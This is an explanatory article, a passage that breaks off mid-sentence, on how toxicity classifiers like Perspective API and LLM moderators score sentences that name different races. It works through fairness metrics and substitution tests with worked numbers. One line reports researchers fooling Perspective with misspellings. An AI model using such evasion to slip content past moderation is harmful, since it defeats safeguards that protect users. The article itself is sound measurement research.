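# Racial bias in toxicity classifiers and LLM moderation: how different race terms are scored

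## How toxicity scores and moderation models judge text

Toxicity classifiers are programs that estimate how likely readers are to find text rude, disrespectful or hateful. Websites use them to sort comments, and AI developers use them to clean the text their models learn from. Most return a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (Jiang and Vosoughi, 2020) reports that in August 2017 Google's Perspective API, the best known of these programs, gave "I am a white man" a score of 0.66 and "I am a black man" a score of 0.80.

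The two sentences differ only in the race term, the word that names a racial or ethnic group, and neither is rude. A website that hid everything scoring above 0.7 would have shown the first and hidden the second. When Jiang and Vosoughi queried Perspective again in 2020, these examples fared better, but harmless tweets still received very high scores. A substitution test swaps one group term for another and compares the results. It works on any system that judges text, including the large language models (LLMs) that now do a growing share of moderation.

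### What the score is supposed to measure

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that built Perspective, defines a toxic comment in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. This definition concerns the comment's effect on a conversation and does not depend on whom the comment targets. Perspective also returns scores for insult, profanity, threat, identity attack and a few other attributes, but most researchers use only the toxicity score.

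Hate speech is different from toxicity. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) quotes UNESCO's definition, which covers communication that attacks or disparages people because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender or another identity. Calling a stranger an idiot is toxic but is not hate speech. Hate speech can also be polite. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a statement that a person's worth correlates with the melanin in their skin, which contains no slur, swearing or race term. Researchers call this implicit hate speech, and classifiers often miss it.

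A harmless tweet with a swear word can get a higher toxicity score than a hateful one. Among the tweets Jiang and Vosoughi scored in 2020, one that used a single swear word in an exclamation about a spider web got 0.91. A tweet calling migrants "illegals" and "INVADERS" got 0.47, and one that used a racial slur for a Black congresswoman got 0.34.

Offensive language is wording that gives offence, whether or not it targets a group or makes anyone leave a discussion. Sentiment, the positive or negative feeling in a text, is even less like toxicity. For example, "My grandmother died last night" is negative but not toxic. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis* (2024) treats sentiment scorers, such as Vader and TextBlob, as separate tools from toxicity scorers, such as Perspective and the open-source Detoxify. A finding about one kind of tool may not apply to the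 other.

### From labelled comments to a threshold

Toxicity classifiers are trained on large sets of comments. Jigsaw has published about 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017, and about 160,000 from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Perspective's deployed models were trained on millions of comments, including some from the New York Times.

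Next, people label the comments. Between 3 and 10 paid raters marked whether each comment was toxic, according to Perspective's developer documentation, as reproduced by ModsysML, a moderation software project. If *k* of *n* raters said yes, the comment's label is *k*/*n*, so 6 out of 10 gives 0.6. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be rude *and* likely to make people leave, but under the raters' instructions either one was enough, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a survey and critique of research that used the service. The model therefore learned a somewhat broader definition of toxicity than the public one.

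*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023) describes Perspective's models as multilingual versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. During training, the model gives each comment a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to bring that score closer to the raters' label. After millions of comments, the scores match the labels fairly well. Nobody writes rules about particular words, but the model learns to associate toxicity with whatever often appears in comments labeled toxic, which can include a word like "black".

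The finished model gives every new text a score. A score of 0.7 is usually taken to mean that 7 in 10 people would find the comment toxic, as *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) explains. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* disputes this because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a test set that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. The paper concludes that a score doesn't correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is, or how many raters would agree.

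The test set's artificial split can greatly affect how likely a comment with a given score is to be toxic. Suppose that in the half-toxic test set, 7 in 10 comments with a score of 0.7 are toxic, which gives odds of 7 to 3. On a site where 1 comment in 20 is toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. If the comments are otherwise similar, the odds for a comment with the same score of 0.7 fall to 7 to 57, or about an 11 percent chance of being toxic.

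The last step is applying a threshold, the score above which a system acts. Site operators choose this threshold, and their choices vary a lot. Perspective's documentation suggested that a platform with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review, while a large publisher might focus on the uncertain comments between 0.3 and 0.7. A plugin from the Coral Project, which makes comment software for news sites, rejects comments above 0.8 by default. With that setting and August 2017 scores, it would have rejected "I am a black woman" (0.85) but accepted "I am a white woman" (0.77).

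### Language models as moderators

Three newer kinds of system use language models, and they differ mainly in where the definition of a violation comes from.

A moderation endpoint is the kind of moderation model most similar to Perspective. A website sends it text and gets back a score for each category of harm. OpenAI's endpoint has thirteen fixed categories. The website can set its own thresholds, but it cannot change what the categories mean. OpenAI can also replace the model behind the endpoint without changing the name.

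Guard models are language models trained to judge whether text breaks a content policy. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two that anyone can download. The prompt contains both the policy and the text to be judged, so a platform can change its rules without retraining the model. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* points out that whoever writes the prompt therefore decides what counts as a violation, and that people rarely keep careful records of prompt versions.

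The third option is to give a general-purpose model a written policy and ask it for a decision. OpenAI promoted GPT-4 for this some years ago, and Boicel quotes the company's claim that the model could interpret long policy documents and adapt instantly when they changed. After her own informal tests, Boicel was not convinced that LLMs were ready for the job, but the models she tested are now several generations old.

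A general-purpose model can be given a written policy stating that mentioning a race is not a violation, which was not possible with Perspective. But the model still has the associations it learned in training, and the policy may not override them. The model may also return only a yes or no, without a score. A substitution test then has to count how often the answer changes when the race term is changed, instead of comparing two scores.

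### False positives and false negatives

All of these systems can flag acceptable text (a false positive) or miss toxic or hateful text (a false negative). Many false positives amount to over-moderation, and many false negatives amount to under-moderation.

*Lost in Moderation* tested five commercial services in 2024 with more than five million queries. The counts below are the services' error rates on Civil Comments, converted to mistakes per 1,000 acceptable comments and per 1,000 toxic comments.

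| Service | Acceptable comments flagged (false positives) | Toxic comments missed (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 75 | 81 |
| Perspective | 33 | 209 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 171 | 256 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 204 | 281 |
| Google Natural Language | 584 | 18 |

Google's general language service, a separate product from Perspective, caught nearly all the toxic comments but also flagged more than half of the acceptable ones. Perspective flagged fewer acceptable comments but missed more toxic ones. Its good result on this dataset counts for somewhat less because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, released the dataset with toxicity labels, and a classifier is more likely to agree with labels based on a similar approach. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements with a lot of implicit hate, Perspective flagged only 12 of every 1,000 acceptable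 texts but missed 754 of every 1,000 hateful ones.

Some of these errors result from the choice of threshold. Raising it reduces false positives but adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, which doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83 percent, although it classified only 62 percent of the texts correctly, because it often scored hateful texts higher than acceptable ones but still below the threshold.

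An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Google's language service flagged 39 percent of the acceptable texts in ToxiGen as a whole. Of the 400 texts about Jewish people, 200 were toxic and 200 acceptable, but the service called 385 toxic. At most 200 of those flags were correct, so at least 185 of the 200 acceptable texts were false positives. If a system scores one group's terms higher than another's, using the same threshold for both will produce this kind of gap even if nobody intends it.

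### What a score can trigger

Removal is the most visible result of a high score, but often the score only puts a comment in a queue for human review. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation. Platforms can also put an age limit or a warning label on a post, block it in some countries, or leave it up but stop recommending it and lower its ranking without telling the author.

A chatbot can refuse to respond when a moderation model flags text. OpenAI's moderation endpoint filters hate speech for ChatGPT. *Lost in Moderation* cites earlier research in which OpenAI's moderation flagged many GPT-written synopses of popular American television shows.

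Toxicity scores are also used to exclude text from AI training data, without the writer knowing. Google, among others, has used Perspective to filter text for language models. Perspective's documentation recommended thresholds of 0.9 or 0.95 for this purpose, warning that lower ones increase the potential for bias. OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a filtering tool, keeps only text that scores 0.5 or less by default. It would have removed both sentences about men at the start of this section, based on their 2017 scores.

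### Perspective's decade

Jigsaw and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team released Perspective in 2017, after a research collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation. The service was free and fast, and its release was well timed, since online abuse was in the news and Germany passed a law later that year requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. Within months, people complained about how Perspective scored identity terms, as Fortune (2017) reported, but the complaints did little to slow its spread.

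The New York Times, Vox Media and Disqus were among the Perspective API's users, and by 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, according to VentureBeat. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* gives a later figure of almost two billion uses a day, by more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages. It also reports that the service let the Times triple the number of articles open to comments.

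Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw is not offering direct help with migration.

Without Perspective, researchers lose a measuring instrument as well as a moderation tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the service, 18 of which were critiques of it. Of the other 223, 83 tested Perspective as one system among others, 50 used it to measure how people talk online, 61 used it to grade language models, and 29 used it to filter training data. The last three groups, 140 papers in all, used Perspective's scores as measurements, so its errors passed directly into their findings.

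One cost was claims that went further than the tool could support. Researchers used toxicity scores to stand in for hate speech, political incivility or the safety of AI models, often without saying that these are different things. When another team compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, the best F1 it could get at any threshold was 0.33. (F1 combines how many of the flagged texts are right with how many of the right texts get flagged. A perfect score is 1.)

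Jigsaw also kept retraining Perspective without giving researchers version numbers to cite. When RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models, was rescored with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Rescoring also changed the order of a ranking of 37 language models. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) found that the shift towards non-toxic was pronounced in prompts containing words such as "black" and "white". A Perspective score for a race term therefore means little without the date of the query, and an old result may no longer describe the service.

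Anyone could show that the scores for two groups differed, but outsiders could not tell whether the gap came from the raters, their instructions or the comments they saw, because Jigsaw did not document who the raters were. When developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model, the grading could not reveal mistakes made in the filtering.

The survey is a position paper that calls for the research community to build and govern its own replacement for Perspective. It acknowledges that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that the closed services in the table above may be no better. The survey also releases Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can continue to study it.

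### What platforms are moving to

The big platforms are moving to LLMs for moderation. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI for content enforcement on its apps over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company was testing LLM-based tools and would cut back on outside moderators. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reported that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta aimed to raise that share to more than 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year.

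*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, lists several advantages of using LLMs for moderation, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less distressing work for human reviewers. It also lists risks, including inherent biases and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. It calls for independent oversight and enough data to check how the systems perform.

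Early reports on Meta's new moderation systems conflict. Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages, and an average can improve while the errors on posts about one group get worse.

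## What equal treatment of race terms could mean

A classifier can treat two groups equally by one measure and unequally by another. For example, if 300 of 1,000 posts that name group A are toxic, and 100 of 1,000 posts that name group B are, a classifier could catch 80 percent of the toxic posts and wrongly flag 10 percent of the acceptable ones for both groups. Its error rates would be equal, but about 23 percent of the flagged posts that name group A would be acceptable, compared with about 53 percent for group B.

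| | Posts naming A | Posts naming B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | 300 | 100 |
| Toxic posts flagged | 240 | 80 |
| Acceptable posts flagged | 70 | 90 |
| All posts flagged | 310 | 170 |
| Share of flags that are right | 77% | 47% |

Even with identical error rates, the classifier can look biased against A because it flags 310 posts about A and only 170 about B. It can also look biased against B, since more than half of its flags on posts about B are mistakes.

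In this section, a post's group is the one it mentions, which may not be the author's own. Most of the measures below come from research on lending and criminal justice, where each decision concerns a person who belongs to a group. They also apply to posts, but results for posts that mention Black people don't show how posts by Black people are treated.

### Equal flag rates

The simplest rule is that a classifier should flag the same share of posts about each group:

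P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(flagged | A) is the share of posts naming A that the classifier flags. Statisticians call this rule demographic parity or statistical parity. You can check it without toxicity labels, which is useful when people disagree about what is toxic.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe two flaws in this rule. It forbids a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in how often posts are toxic, since a perfect classifier would flag 300 posts about A and 100 about B. It also permits careless treatment of one group, since a classifier could pass by flagging 170 toxic posts about A and 170 randomly chosen posts about B, of which only about 17 would be toxic.

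### Equal error rates

Hardt and his co-authors proposed comparing mistakes instead. Their rule, equalized odds, has two parts:

P(flagged | acceptable, A) = P(flagged | acceptable, B)

P(not flagged | toxic, A) = P(not flagged | toxic, B)

The upper line equalizes false positive rates and the lower line equalizes false negative rates. A perfect classifier always meets both conditions. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only the people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. In moderation, the good outcome is that an acceptable post stays up, so equal opportunity requires equal false positive rates.

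A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups but make different kinds of error on each. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark that tests models on unfamiliar data, therefore reports accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments separately. Its classifiers correctly labeled 93 percent of non-toxic comments mentioning Christians, but only 72 percent of those mentioning Black people and 73 percent of those mentioning white people. The order reversed on toxic comments, with accuracy of 69 percent for Christians, 80 percent for Black people and 79 percent for white people.

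Equal error rates also have limitations. Rates that are equal at one threshold may differ at another. Measuring them requires trusting the labels. As the table above shows, equal error rates also don't limit the share of flags that are wrong.

### Why the measures conflict

The share of flags that are right is called precision, and equal precision across groups is called predictive parity:

P(toxic | flagged, A) = P(toxic | flagged, B)

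Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that ties precision to the error rates. Write *p* for a group's base rate, the share of posts about it that are toxic. Then:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

For A, this is (0.3/0.7) × (70/240) × 0.8 = 0.1. For B, it is (0.1/0.9) × (90/80) × 0.8 = 0.1. If *p* differs between groups but precision and the false negative rate are the same, the false positive rate must differ.

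To reach 77 percent precision for B as well, while still catching 80 of the 100 toxic posts, the platform would have to cut the wrong flags on posts about B from 90 to about 23. The false positive rate for B would fall to 2.6 percent, and an acceptable post about A would be nearly four times as likely to be flagged as one about B. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the general point that when base rates are unequal, detection of toxic posts and precision can both be equal across groups only if the false positive rates differ.

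Chouldechova was explaining a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. Because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data reoffended, a tool with equal precision had to have unequal error rates.

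A more general result covers scores as well as yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the posts about A that score 0.7, 70 percent are toxic. The same goes for B, and for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: acceptable posts about A and about B have the same average score.
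- Balance for the positive class: toxic posts about A and about B have the same average score.

They prove that all three can hold only if the classifier predicts perfectly or the two base rates are equal. Let *x* be the average score of acceptable posts and *y* the average score of toxic posts, both the same for the two groups. Calibration makes the average score of all posts about a group equal to the group's base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, or *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. If *y* is less than 1, then *p*/(1 − *p*) equals *x*/(1 − *y*), which is the same for both groups, so their base rates are equal. If *y* is 1, then *x* is 0 and prediction is perfect.

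The theorem applies to human moderators as well as software. It also holds approximately, since a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) extends the conflict to another measure for yes-or-no decisions, the ratio of flagged posts to truly toxic posts. In the example, that ratio is 1.03 for A and 1.7 for B.

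Base rates of toxicity differ in real comment data. In Civil Comments, 8 percent of all comments are labelled toxic, but 28 percent of those that mention gay people are, according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). Raters assigned these labels, so if they judge the same words more harshly when they concern one group, part of the difference comes from how they labelled the comments.

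No theorem can settle which measure matters most. Someone whose acceptable post is removed has suffered a false positive, however precise the classifier is overall. A moderator reviewing flagged posts will notice low precision first.

### Fifty-six language models compared

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, compare the flag rates of 56 LLMs. They reused answers from an earlier benchmark, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, in which each model read comments from Civil Comments and said whether they were toxic. Of the 2,000 comments, 1,000 mention Black people and 1,000 mention white people. The measure is the absolute difference between the two flag rates:

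gap = |P(flagged | Black) − P(flagged | white)|

The gaps run from 0.0 to 76.1 percentage points. A few of the models show how little the gap has to do with accuracy:

| Model | Gap (percentage points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE Base 3B | 76.1 | 53.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 44.0 | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.1 | 72.0% |
| RedPajama-INCITE Instruct 3B | 9.1 | 72.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.3 | 51.4% |
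| OpenAI text-ada-001 | 0.0 | 70.6% |

A model can have a gap of zero without identifying any toxic comments. If it answered "not toxic" every time, its accuracy would be 70.6 percent, because 29.4 percent of the comments are toxic. Four of the models have exactly this gap and accuracy.

The other gaps are also hard to read on their own. Because the measure is an absolute value, it leaves out which group's comments the model flagged more. The comments about Black people and about white people are different comments, not copies with one word changed. And Kher and colleagues say that a fair classifier would have a low gap, which assumes that toxic comments are about equally common in both halves of the test. If they aren't, a classifier with equal error rates will show a gap anyway, of this size:

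gap = |(share of toxic comments caught − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates)|

In the example with groups A and B, this is (0.8 − 0.1) × (0.3 − 0.1), or 14 points. So a gap of a few points could come entirely from the comments. The gap of 76.1 points is too large for that, because the base rates would differ by only 58.8 points even if all 588 toxic comments in the test mentioned the same race. RedPajama-INCITE Base 3B must therefore have made errors at different rates for the two groups.

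All 56 models are several generations old, so the figures say little about the models that platforms use now.

### Comparing scores without a threshold

A platform can change its threshold at any time, and a gap in flag rates or error rates may grow or vanish when it does. Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, therefore built three measures from the threshold-free AUC. They compare comments that mention a group (the subgroup) with all the other comments (the background):

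- Subgroup AUC = P(a toxic subgroup comment scores higher than an acceptable subgroup comment). A low value means the classifier can't tell toxic from acceptable within the group.
- BPSN AUC = P(a toxic background comment scores higher than an acceptable subgroup comment). The letters stand for "background positive, subgroup negative". A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC = P(a toxic subgroup comment scores higher than an acceptable background comment). The letters stand for "background negative, subgroup positive". A low value warns of false negatives.

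In a simulation in which the subgroup's scores were much too high, BPSN AUC fell to 0.76 while the other two stayed at 1.0. A smaller upward shift left all three at 0.99 or above, because every toxic comment still scored higher than nearly every acceptable one. Such a shift can still matter when a site flags comments above a fixed threshold. If acceptable comments score 0.3 in general but 0.6 when they name a certain group, and toxic comments score 0.9, all three AUCs are perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag every acceptable comment that names the group.

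To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap. For acceptable comments it is:

½ − P(an acceptable background comment scores higher than an acceptable subgroup comment)

The average equality gap runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means that neither group of sentences tends to score higher. The two kinds of measure gave different results for the word "black". On 77,000 simple sentences built from templates, a later version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 1.0 for "black" but an average equality gap of 0.32. An acceptable sentence containing "black" therefore scored at least as high as an acceptable sentence with some other identity term about 82 percent of the time.

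Borkan and colleagues found that all the measures in this suite can look normal even when a group's scores are more spread out than everyone else's. This happens when the group's scores have the same average as the others and do not overlap with those of the opposite class. Like the error rates, the suite also depends on reliable labels.

### Changing only the race term

The measures so far depend on how scores or flags line up with labels and groups across a set of posts. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes, one of which may seem fair and the other unfair, can produce exactly the same statistics of this kind. A substitution test avoids part of this problem by changing only the race term and keeping the rest of the sentence fixed.

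Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define the score gap under substitution. Let *f*(*x*) be the score of sentence *x*, and let *x*′ be a version of it with a different identity term. Then:

gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over all the versions *x*′

The gap for a whole dataset is the average of the gaps for its sentences. In the unmodified classifier, "Some people are gay" scored 0.98 and "Some people are straight" scored 0.02, a gap of 0.96. Across short, acceptable comments from a real forum, the average gap was 0.14.

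This measure needs no labels, but without them it can't show whether the scores are right. When Garg and colleagues trained a classifier on text in which a single placeholder replaced every identity term, both sentences scored 0.61. The gap was zero, and a site with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged both. Because the gap is an absolute value, it also doesn't show which term raised the score, so researchers who want to know the direction have to report the scores themselves.

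A classifier can have equal error rates across race terms and still fail a substitution test, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a test set has "Black" only in posts about policing and "white" only in posts about schools. A classifier could judge all of these posts correctly, and so have equal error rates, but misjudge the same posts with the race terms swapped, which the test set doesn't contain. Another classifier could give each post and its swapped version identical scores but judge only the policing posts correctly, so its error rate would be higher for posts containing "white".

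Within-template excess error combines substitution with labels. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, use HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech classifiers. It has 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Let *e*(*t*, *g*) be 1 if the classifier gets template *t* wrong for group *g*, and 0 if it gets it right. The excess error for *g* is:

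average over templates *t* of [*e*(*t*, *g*) − average of *e*(*t*, *h*) over the other six groups *h*]

A template counts as 1 in the average if the classifier gets it wrong only for *g*, and as 0 if the classifier gets it wrong for all seven groups. Wang and Song calculate the measure separately for hateful and non-hateful templates, which gives an excess false negative rate and an excess false positive rate, respectively.

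Using identical templates for every group can change the measured gap considerably. The model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of HateCheck's non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Most of the model's false positives for Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

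Because of this control, the measure leaves out sentences that make sense for only one group and doesn't count mistakes that affect all groups equally. Short templates are also much simpler than real posts. HateCheck has no templates for white people, so it can't compare "Black" with "white".

### Should the score stay the same?

Substitution tests rest on an argument that papers seldom spell out:

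1. A toxicity score should depend only on how rude, disrespectful or hateful a text is.
2. Naming a race is not rude, disrespectful or hateful.
3. Two sentences that differ only in the race term have all their other words in common.
4. Changing the race term does not change what those other words mean or imply.
5. So the two sentences are equally toxic and should get the same score.

The argument holds for "I am a white man" and "I am a black man", so nothing justifies the 0.14 difference between their Perspective scores in 2017.

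Premise 1 is more contestable than it looks. Perspective's score predicts how readers will react. If readers take more offence at a sentence when it names one race rather than another, accurate scores for the two versions will differ. Anyone who still wants equal scores wants something other than accurate prediction.

Premise 2 holds for neutral terms such as "Black" and "Latino" but not for slurs, so a fair test should not swap a neutral term for a slur.

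Premise 4 fails most often. Garg and colleagues use the term asymmetric counterfactuals for pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity term but deserve different scores. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't. "Black power" is a slogan of a movement for Black political and economic strength, while "white power" is a white supremacist slogan. "Of course he can't drive, he's Asian" repeats a familiar insulting stereotype, and the sentence hardly makes sense with "white" in place of "Asian."

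Some swaps fail because a race term has another meaning. "Black" is also a colour, so a program that swaps words without checking their meaning will turn "black coffee" into "Asian coffee". Other sentences need more than one change, so the Jewish counterpart of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple".

Requiring equal scores for asymmetric pairs can do harm. If "white power" has to score as low as "black power", the classifier will miss a hateful slogan. Garg and colleagues warn that such a requirement can hurt the more vulnerable group, and they found some evidence of this in their results. They trained a classifier to give nearly equal scores when identity terms changed. Among toxic comments containing identity terms, the new classifier caught 20 that the original had missed, none of them asymmetric, but missed 83 that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that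 27 of those 83 had an asymmetric counterpart. By that judgement, asymmetry accounts for about a third of the lost detections, but not the other 56.

Their partial solution is to concentrate on acceptable comments. Most swaps leave these acceptable, so it is reasonable to expect equal scores. A comment that is toxic only because it attacks a particular group becomes harmless after most swaps, so its score should change. "Black power" is an exception among acceptable comments, because swapping in "white" makes it unacceptable. The rule also doesn't cover insults that would be toxic whichever race they named. Whether those should get the same score for every race is both a linguistic and a moral question.

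### One standard, different scores

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with tests. If one group of students does worse on a maths test, its members may know less maths, or the test may partly measure something else, such as familiarity with the vocabulary in its word problems. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. For a toxicity classifier, the condition is:

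P(score | true toxicity, A) = P(score | true toxicity, B)

Invariance means applying the same standard to every group, which can still produce different scores. "White power" can score higher than "black power" if it is more toxic, but "I am a white man" and "I am a black man" must get the same score.

Wang and Song looked for failures of invariance in four LLMs in September 2026. On HateCheck, every model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful statements) above 0.95. They asked each model to explain its answers. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed the hate in "I really can't stand women like you", describing it as personal dislike of one individual, but it called the same sentence about trans people hate speech against a group. Its explanations differed in this way for 22 of the 30 templates that it missed for women. None of the four models had a clear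 excess of missed hate for Black people. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the explanations are evidence of the standard the model states, and only indirect evidence of the one it uses.

Invariance is hard to test because nobody can observe true toxicity. Researchers use human labels instead, and raters may apply different standards to different groups. Suppose raters mark harmless posts about group A as toxic but would have accepted the same posts about group B. A classifier that copies the raters perfectly will have no recorded errors for either group, so it will pass every test of equal error rates while holding posts about A to a stricter standard.

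## When naming a race raises the toxicity score

Even if raters label every comment correctly, a classifier trained on their labels can learn to treat a neutral race term as a sign of toxicity. This happens when the term is more common in toxic comments than in others. That pattern is likely, because people who attack a group usually name it. A sentence may then score higher because it names a race, or because it names one race instead of another.

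### How a neutral word becomes a sign of toxicity

Suppose a site has 100,000 labelled comments, 10,000 of them toxic, and two group terms that each appear in 1,000 comments:

| | Toxic comments | Other comments | Share that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain term A | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Contain term B | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| All comments | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |

A naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest kinds, starts with the odds that any comment is toxic, here 1 to 9, and multiplies them by a factor for each word. The factor is the word's frequency in toxic comments divided by its frequency in other comments:

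factor for A = (600 / 10,000) ÷ (400 / 90,000) = 13.5

factor for B = (200 / 10,000) ÷ (800 / 90,000) = 2.25

If all the other words in a neutral sentence are equally common in toxic and non-toxic comments, each has a factor of 1. With neither A nor B, the sentence has odds of 1/9, a score of 0.10. Adding A raises the odds to 1/9 × 13.5 = 1.5, a score of 0.60. Adding B instead raises them to 1/9 × 2.25 = 0.25, a score of 0.20.

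The classifier is right about A on average, since 60 percent of the comments that contain it are toxic, but it wrongly applies that average to a sentence with nothing rude in it. The score for B is also too high, and a substitution test that only compared A with B would not detect this.

The gap also depends on the other words in the sentence. If their factors multiply to 4 in a hostile sentence and to 30 in an openly abusive one, the scores are:

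| Rest of the sentence | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (factor 1) | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Hostile (factor 4) | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Openly abusive (factor 30) | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The gap is small for openly abusive sentences because no score can go above 1. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier flags the hostile sentence when it targets A but misses it when it targets B. Uneven data can therefore cause false positives for one group and false negatives for another.

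More data can fix the problem without changing the labels or the method. If the site adds 5,000 harmless comments that contain A, only 600 of the 6,000 comments with A are toxic, and the neutral sentence scores 0.10.

Naive Bayes scores each word separately. The neural networks behind Perspective take context into account, so they can learn that "I am a ___ man" is harmless whichever group it names, but only if the training data contain enough harmless sentences of that kind.

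### The complaints of 2017

*You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a 2017 blog post from ConceptNet, an open database of word meanings, lists Perspective scores for pairs of similar sentences. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 0.09, and "Let's go get Mexican food" scored 0.29. "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 0.04, while the same sentence with the name "Shaniqua" scored 0.21. "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 0.37, and the same statement about Islam scored 0.66.

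The blogger blamed word2vec, a program that represents words by the contexts they appear in. In an April 2018 update, the blogger conceded that Perspective didn't use word2vec, but maintained that it had learned the same biases. The blogger also reported that the Perspective team attributed the higher scores for names like "DeShawn" to the way the model handled words outside its vocabulary, and noted that the typical white American names were all in the vocabulary. If the team was right, the gap between names still came from uneven data, but because the data had too few examples of names like "DeShawn" rather than too many toxic ones.

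Critics picked these sentences because the scores looked bad, so the sentences don't show how large the typical gap was. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 13* lists six reports from 2017 with different complaints, including one in Tablet that Perspective had "a problem with Jews", one in Infowars that it flagged conservative comments, and one about researchers who fooled it with misspellings.

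According to Google's own account, *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels before the complaints and found them accurate. After the complaints, a second audit found that most of the training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. The labels were correct, but the model had seen too few harmless comments with these terms to learn that the terms were neutral.

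### What the word counts show

The word counts that Jigsaw's researchers published support this account for "gay" but not for race terms. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They drew up a list of 51 identity terms and compared how often each one appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. About 9.6 percent of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training set, the share of comments with each term that were toxic was roughly:

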